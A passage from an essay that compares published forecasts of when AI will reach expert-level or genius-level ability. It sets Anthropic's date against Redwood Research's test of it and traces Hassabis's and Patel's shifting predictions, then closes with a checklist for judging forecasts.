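3. **Leave the speed to people who follow trends.** They should extend the measure from at least two starting dates and publish both answers. An expert who wants a slower rate should have to name the cause and say how much it takes off.
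4. **Ask AI researchers what could bend the curve.** Staff at the companies know the most about new methods, and academics have less to gain from optimism. Their answers should stay separate, because an average would hide the disagreement about whether AI will speed up its own development.
5. **Ask experimenters how long confirmation would take.** Neither a mathematician nor an AI researcher is likely to know how many years it takes to build a detector.
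6. **Let practiced forecasters turn all this into probabilities.** Half of them should give years and half should give chances by fixed dates. If the two halves are 20 years apart, the reader should see both.
7. **Keep different definitions apart.** Adamczewski could merge tasks and occupations because he took them for the same event. Solving a posed problem and finding a new principle are different events, and an average of their dates would be the date of neither.
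8. **Repeat the questions every few months, in the same words.** The old answers should stay next to the new ones, so that anyone can see who changed their mind, when, and after which result.

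## Comparing published forecasts on the same milestone

Few published forecasts come from such a careful division of labor. Most are a sentence or two from one person, often in an interview, and headlines tend to give the year without the definition. Anyone comparing two forecasts has to find out what each date refers to and how likely the forecaster thinks it is.

### Anthropic's date and Redwood's test of it

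Dario Amodei's "powerful AI" would be "smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields". It would also work alone on tasks that take weeks and run as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. In March 2025 Anthropic told the White House's science office that it expected such systems in late 2026 or early 2027. According to Redwood Research, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark confirmed in September 2025 that the company still held roughly this view.

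Anthropic's forecast is for genius across multiple fields, and its date marks when an AI has the ability, not when it makes discoveries. Anthropic gave no probability or conditions, so the date could be a median or a mode. "We expect" sounds like a probability above 50%, but the company's leaders have also said "could". Redwood reads the forecast as about 50%. Anthropic sells the models it is forecasting. It also gave the date in policy advice, and an early date makes that advice more urgent.

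Nobody can easily check whether a machine is smarter than a Nobel laureate, so Redwood replaced the phrase with three abilities:

1. The AI can advance AI research without human help, at least as fast as people would.
2. In most relevant fields, it can take over nearly all the remote research work of any one company or laboratory.
3. It can do the vast majority of remote white-collar jobs, with enough copies for perhaps a quarter of such work in the US.

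If AI obviously can't do any of these by the start of July 2027, Redwood will consider the prediction false. The test is practical, but it measures automation rather than genius. An AI could pass by doing the work of many competent researchers without producing a single idea worthy of a Nobel Prize.

Redwood also worked backward from March 2027 to find out what would have to happen first, mostly by compressing the *AI 2027* scenario to 60% of its length.

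| Date | Engineering tasks that AI usually completes | Speed-up of research engineers |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | A day of human work | 1.8 times |
| June 2026 | Two weeks | Almost 3 times |
| September 2026 | Many months | About 5 times |
| December 2026 | Virtually all research engineering | |
| February 2027 | Virtually all AI research | |

According to METR's November figures, the 50% time horizon is about 40 hours. Redwood guesses that the horizon on a company's own engineering tasks is half as long, which gives 20 hours, or two and a half working days. The schedule had AI reaching that point around April 2026, so AI is about seven months behind. Anthropic's staff estimate a speed-up of about 12 times, which suggests AI is ahead of schedule, but people tend to overestimate such gains.

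Redwood underestimated AI progress. In the fall of 2025 it put the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at about 6%, mainly because trends pointed to slower progress. METR's trend at the time implied a time horizon of 16 hours by the end of 2026, but the real figure is two and a half times that. Redwood is probably right that early 2027 is too soon, though 6% now looks a little low. It also thought powerful AI was more likely than not within ten years, so its median is no later than 2035.

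### Hassabis's moving date

Demis Hassabis gave at least four different forecasts in 2026. heise online reported the one from Davos, and a Chinese news report, 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), covers the other three.

| When | Wait for AGI | Years implied |
|---|---|---|
| January, Davos | Five to ten years | 2031–2036 |
| April | Very likely within five years | By spring 2031 |
| June, Stanford | Three to five years, within a year either way | Mid-2029 to mid-2031, or a year outside that |
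| October, *The Wall Street Journal* | Two to three years | Late 2028 to late 2029 |

Anyone who quotes him as expecting AGI around 2030, plus or minus a year, is using the June version. Kanchwala notes that news outlets disagree about the earlier figures. Some of the change in his forecasts may also come from the wording. Someone who says "very likely within five years" could mean an 85% chance by 2031, and might well have a best guess of 2029. But the January and October ranges don't overlap, so he must have changed his mind about something.

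It is hard to tell what led him to the earlier date. In January he said that AI still needed breakthroughs in learning continuously, using its context efficiently and planning over long periods. The October report gives the progress of Isomorphic Labs, the drug company he runs, as one reason for the earlier date. Isomorphic raised $2.1 billion in May and plans to apply for its first human trial by the end of the year, but the funding and the planned trial are weak evidence about any of the three breakthroughs.

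Demis Hassabis's definition of AGI is among the most demanding. He says it must have all the cognitive abilities that people have, "And I mean all", and he has named Einstein, Picasso and Mozart as the standard. Taken literally, this requires genius in several fields, including the arts. He gave his date in a remark, without a probability or stated conditions, although in April he called computing power the biggest bottleneck. As the founder of Google DeepMind and head of Isomorphic, he also has an interest in people believing his forecast.

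One of the first things he wants to do with AGI is work with it and some great human scientists on the next level of physics. His forecast is therefore for when a machine could help find a new theory, and the theory would come later.

### Patel's change of mind

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, was still "moderately bearish in the short term" in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. AI companies were paying for practice environments in which models learned to use a web browser or Excel, which he thought made no sense if the companies were close to building something that learned like a person. Earlier in 2026, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away.

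On November 13, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), Patel predicted that AI would be "at least as good as the best human experts in every field" by 2030, and plausibly in 2027. He expected AI to match the best human AI researchers first, within a couple of years and possibly a couple of months. He describes top-level expertise in every field, which, like TED-AI, falls slightly short of multi-field genius.

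He changed his mind mainly because of progress in mathematics. In 2023, models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2026 one solved the Navier–Stokes problem in 88 hours. He argues that AI research is an even better target for them, because a company gets the full value of a trick that makes training cheaper at once, even if no one can explain it, while a mathematician may learn little from an answer without a theory.

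He supports this with METR's report and figures from the companies. Anthropic said that Claude led more than 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. At OpenAI, the 10% of researchers who used AI most increased their use of coding agents from about $1,000 a day to more than $7,000 over the summer. The OpenAI figure measures AI use, which could rise sevenfold without researchers working seven times as fast.

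The step from AI research to every other field is the most debatable. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel concedes that current AI is worse than people at almost everything, and says that GPT-6 can solve a Millennium Prize Problem but can't edit his videos. He expects automated research to produce as much progress in one year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6. He also expects the gains to spread to other fields because learning methods are general. Researchers invented the transformer for translation, for example, and it turned out to be good at making images too.

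One critic, Cindy Wu, replied that most of the work is turning vague goals into something a machine can measure. Patel suggested measures such as how quickly an AI masters a video game it has never seen, or how quickly an AI that has read nothing written after 1700 works out general relativity. The video game measure would be useful soon, but the shortage of old text that limits other cut-off tests also limits the relativity measure.

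Patel gives no percentage and no condition about a slowdown. He doesn't work for an AI company, though one sponsor of his podcast sells tools for AI agents. His forecast isn't independent of the AI Futures Project's, because both rely on METR's report and Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, helped him research and write the essay.

### Three people who expect a longer wait

In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (2026), Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, accepts much of what Patel says about engineering. He expects models to be superhuman within a few years at working on the software that runs training across many chips. Experiments will become much easier, but in his view this "will not make our models dramatically different in nature". He argues that when anyone can get code written, progress will be limited by a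 shortage of good ideas.

TasteVal's test of research taste, published the same month, counts against part of Lambert's argument but not against his larger claim, since a model can be good at tinkering with language models without being able to invent what comes after them. Lambert also has a small stake, because he is a researcher who thinks research ideas are about to become more valuable. He gives no date for anything beyond engineering, so his view can't be placed on a timeline.

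Toby Ord's median forecast for transformative AI is 2038. In a more recent essay on mathematics, which Patel quotes, Ord grants that AI systems are starting to automate proof but finds "very little evidence that they can ask powerful questions" or open up new fields. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize Problem without that ability. Both are right, because Ord is using the strict definition of single-field genius and Patel the lenient one. Ord has long warned about the dangers of AI, so a late date does not make his warnings more persuasive.

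Ege Erdil, the third forecaster, gives a median of 2040 for full automation in Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), mainly because he doubts that AI can keep speeding up its own development on a fixed supply of chips. He still expects that by next year AI will be able to beat any video game on the online store Steam and robots will fold laundry at roughly human speed. Erdil works at Google DeepMind, whose founder expects AGI more than a decade before Erdil's median, so a person's forecast can't be reliably inferred from their employer.

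Terence Tao also took the longer view of mathematics before the autumn's results, when he told Patel that teams of people and AI would dominate the subject "for a lot longer". The Riemann proof fits that description well, but the proof of local smoothing, which OpenAI's model found, fits it less well. Tao didn't give a date, though, and he was talking about who does the work, not how good it is.

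### The forecasts side by side

Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, gave a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year in Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026). He spoke as a private citizen and assumed that nobody slows down. The AI Futures Project makes the same assumption in its forecast. Lifland and colleagues use that forecast to argue for an urgent pause, so an early date helps their case.

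| Forecaster | What the AI must be or do | Nearest milestone | Date | Kind of date and condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei and Anthropic, March 2025 | "smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields" | Multi-field genius | Late 2026 or early 2027 | Expectation, perhaps 50%; no condition stated |
| Redwood Research, fall 2025 | The same, as three kinds of automation | Domain expertise in most fields | 6% by early 2027, over 50% by 2035 | Probabilities; no condition stated |
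| Hassabis, October 2026 | All human cognitive abilities | Multi-field genius | Late 2028 to late 2029 | Remark; no condition stated |
| Patel, November 2026 | Equal to "the best human experts in every field" | Domain expertise in every field | By 2030 | Expectation without a percentage; no condition stated |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | "better than top human experts at virtually all tasks" | Domain expertise in every field | 35–65% before 2028 | Probability; no substantial deliberate slowdown |
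| Christiano, November 2026 | "powerful enough to overthrow the government" | Probably beyond multi-field genius | 33% by November 2027 | Probability; no slowdown |
| Erdil, November 2026 | "more competent than any human expert" | Domain expertise in every field, at least | About 20% before 2029 | Probability of getting there through an intelligence explosion |
| Erdil, November 2026 | "full automation" | Unclear | 2040 | Median |
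| Ord, July 2026 | At least doubles the pace of science | None of the three | 2038 | Median |
| Lambert, October 2026 | Superhuman at engineering for AI training | Domain expertise in one trade | "a few years" | Remark |
| AI Impacts survey, 2023 | Every task, better and more cheaply than workers | Domain expertise, physical work included | 2047 | 50% point of averaged answers; science continues undisturbed |
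| AI Impacts survey, 2023 | Every occupation, on the same terms | The same | 2116 | The same, without the condition |

None of the forecasters calls their date the single most likely one (the mode), though Anthropic's may be. The only interest the survey's respondents all shared was working on AI.

### Expertise in every field

Forecasts are easiest to compare for AI that equals top human experts at virtually all cognitive work, because this milestone has the most forecasts and several of them give probabilities. Erdil's figure only runs to the end of 2028, so it makes sense to compare the forecasts at that date.

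| Forecaster | Chance by the end of 2028 | What the conversion involves |
|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project | More than 50% | Nothing; he answered the same question as Erdil |
| AI Futures Project as a group | At least 35–65% | Their figure is for a year earlier, so it is a minimum |
| Christiano | At least 33% | His figure is also for a year earlier and describes a more powerful AI |
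| Erdil | About 20% | A minimum, in case AI gets there without an explosion |
| AI Impacts survey | Just over 10% | The survey gave 10% by 2027, with physical tasks included |

The most common dates for this milestone run from 2027 to 2047, but the probabilities for 2028 differ by only about a factor of five. Kokotajlo and Erdil are even closer, with odds of about 1 to 1 and 1 to 4. Erdil would reach about 50% after a single observation that is four times as likely if an explosion is coming as if it isn't. Patel expected them to debate but found they agreed on much more than he had thought.

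Whether a forecast allows for a slowdown in AI development accounts for more of the difference. Suppose there is a 25% chance that governments or companies slow development enough to rule out AI of this kind in 2027. Allowing for that would lower the AI Futures Project's 35–65% to 26–49%. Hassabis and Patel don't say whether their dates allow for a slowdown, so nobody can make the same correction for them.

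Comparing forecasts on the same milestone can also reveal disagreement. Hassabis and Patel both give a date of roughly 2029, but Hassabis's is for an AI that could equal Einstein, while Patel's is for expert-level AI. If Hassabis thinks expert-level AI will come well before an AI that could equal Einstein, he expects it earlier than Patel does. But he may expect both at about the same time, in which case he and Patel agree. It isn't clear from his published remarks which he expects.

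### Genius in one field and in many

The gaps between forecasts for single-field genius depend on the field. By the lenient definition, AI reached that level in mathematics in 2026. Matching the definitions cannot reconcile that date with AI Impacts' 2054 median for solving a famous open problem.

Nobody in the table gives a date for a new theory in physics, so there is almost nothing to compare. If Hassabis's AGI arrived in late 2029, found a theory within a year and had to wait four years for confirmation, as general relativity did, physicists would accept the theory around 2034. But the time to find the theory and the time to confirm it are both guesses. Grant Sanderson, the mathematics popularizer, told Patel in June that verifying a conceptual breakthrough can take a century. Ord's date of 2038 doesn't help either, because science could go twice as fast by producing thousands of ordinary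 results and none that ranks with Einstein's.

The cleanest comparison for multi-field genius is between Anthropic and Redwood, since Redwood started from Anthropic's description. For the same date, Anthropic's forecast was about 50% and Redwood's was 6%, and almost all of that gap remains after allowing for the slight difference in their definitions. Christiano's superintelligence would presumably include genius in many fields, but an AI could do von Neumann's work without the power to overthrow a government, so his one in three is a minimum for this milestone too.

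### What still divides the forecasters

Each of the remaining gaps comes down to one or two choices.

**Threshold.** This explains why Erdil can give both 20% before 2029 and a median of 2040, if full automation means every job and not only work at a desk. It also explains why Ord can be unmoved by the proofs that changed Patel's mind. A lower threshold brings a date closer, but often by less than people expect. When Kokotajlo lowered his threshold for the Automated Coder from three years to one, he also cut the doubling time from 5.5 months to four, as Kokotajlo and colleagues reported. From a horizon of 1.5 hours, with steady doubling, the sums are:

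before: 5.5 × log₂(6,000 ÷ 1.5) ≈ 66 months

after: 4 × log₂(2,000 ÷ 1.5) ≈ 42 months

The faster doubling accounts for 18 of the 24 months and the lower threshold for the other six. His published median moved less, by about a year and a half, because the group's model has many other parts.

Much of the gap between Anthropic's and Redwood's forecasts is in the growth rate. Redwood extended METR's trend, while Anthropic's date required much faster progress. Actual growth has been between the two. People who accept the same measurements can still disagree about whether each doubling gets easier, which Lifland and colleagues say can lead to "vastly different predictions".

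**Self-acceleration.** Erdil says his main disagreement with Kokotajlo and Christiano is about self-acceleration. He gives a 10–20% chance that, over the next three years, AI will keep improving itself on the same chips until it makes about ten years of progress in six months. Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. Disagreement about self-acceleration also explains the rest of the gap between Redwood and Anthropic, because Redwood thought AI could greatly speed up engineers before overall progress changed much. METR's later findings at Anthropic lend some support to the company's view.

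**Correlation between fields.** Patel's forecast requires nearly all fields to advance together soon after AI research does. Lambert expects superb engineering without general superintelligence, so one field can advance far ahead of the rest. In the earlier example of ten fields, the assumed correlation alone could move the date for all ten by up to 13 years. Nobody in the table states a correlation, so this difference is the hardest to measure.

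### A checklist for the next forecast

1. **Find the latest version and its month.** Hassabis's earliest year for AGI moved from 2031 to 2028 between January and October.
2. **Write down what the date is for.** Mowshowitz lists six events that people in these debates may be timing, from the making of a capable system to the death of everyone on Earth. For genius, separate the ability, the discovery and its acceptance.
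3. **Name the result that would prove the forecast wrong, and by when.** If the forecaster hasn't done so, do what Redwood did for Anthropic.
4. **Check what kind of number it is.** Don't compare a remark or a mode with somebody else's median.
5. **Look for the "if".** Multiply by your own estimate of the chance that nobody slows development.
6. **Ask for a probability by a shared date.** Medians 13 years apart can conceal a difference between 50% and 20%.
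7. **Count the independent sources, then look at the interests.** Three forecasts that rest on one METR report are closer to one forecast than to three.
8. **Find the choice that does the most work.** Change the threshold, growth rate, self-acceleration or correlation, one at a time, and see which moves the date most.
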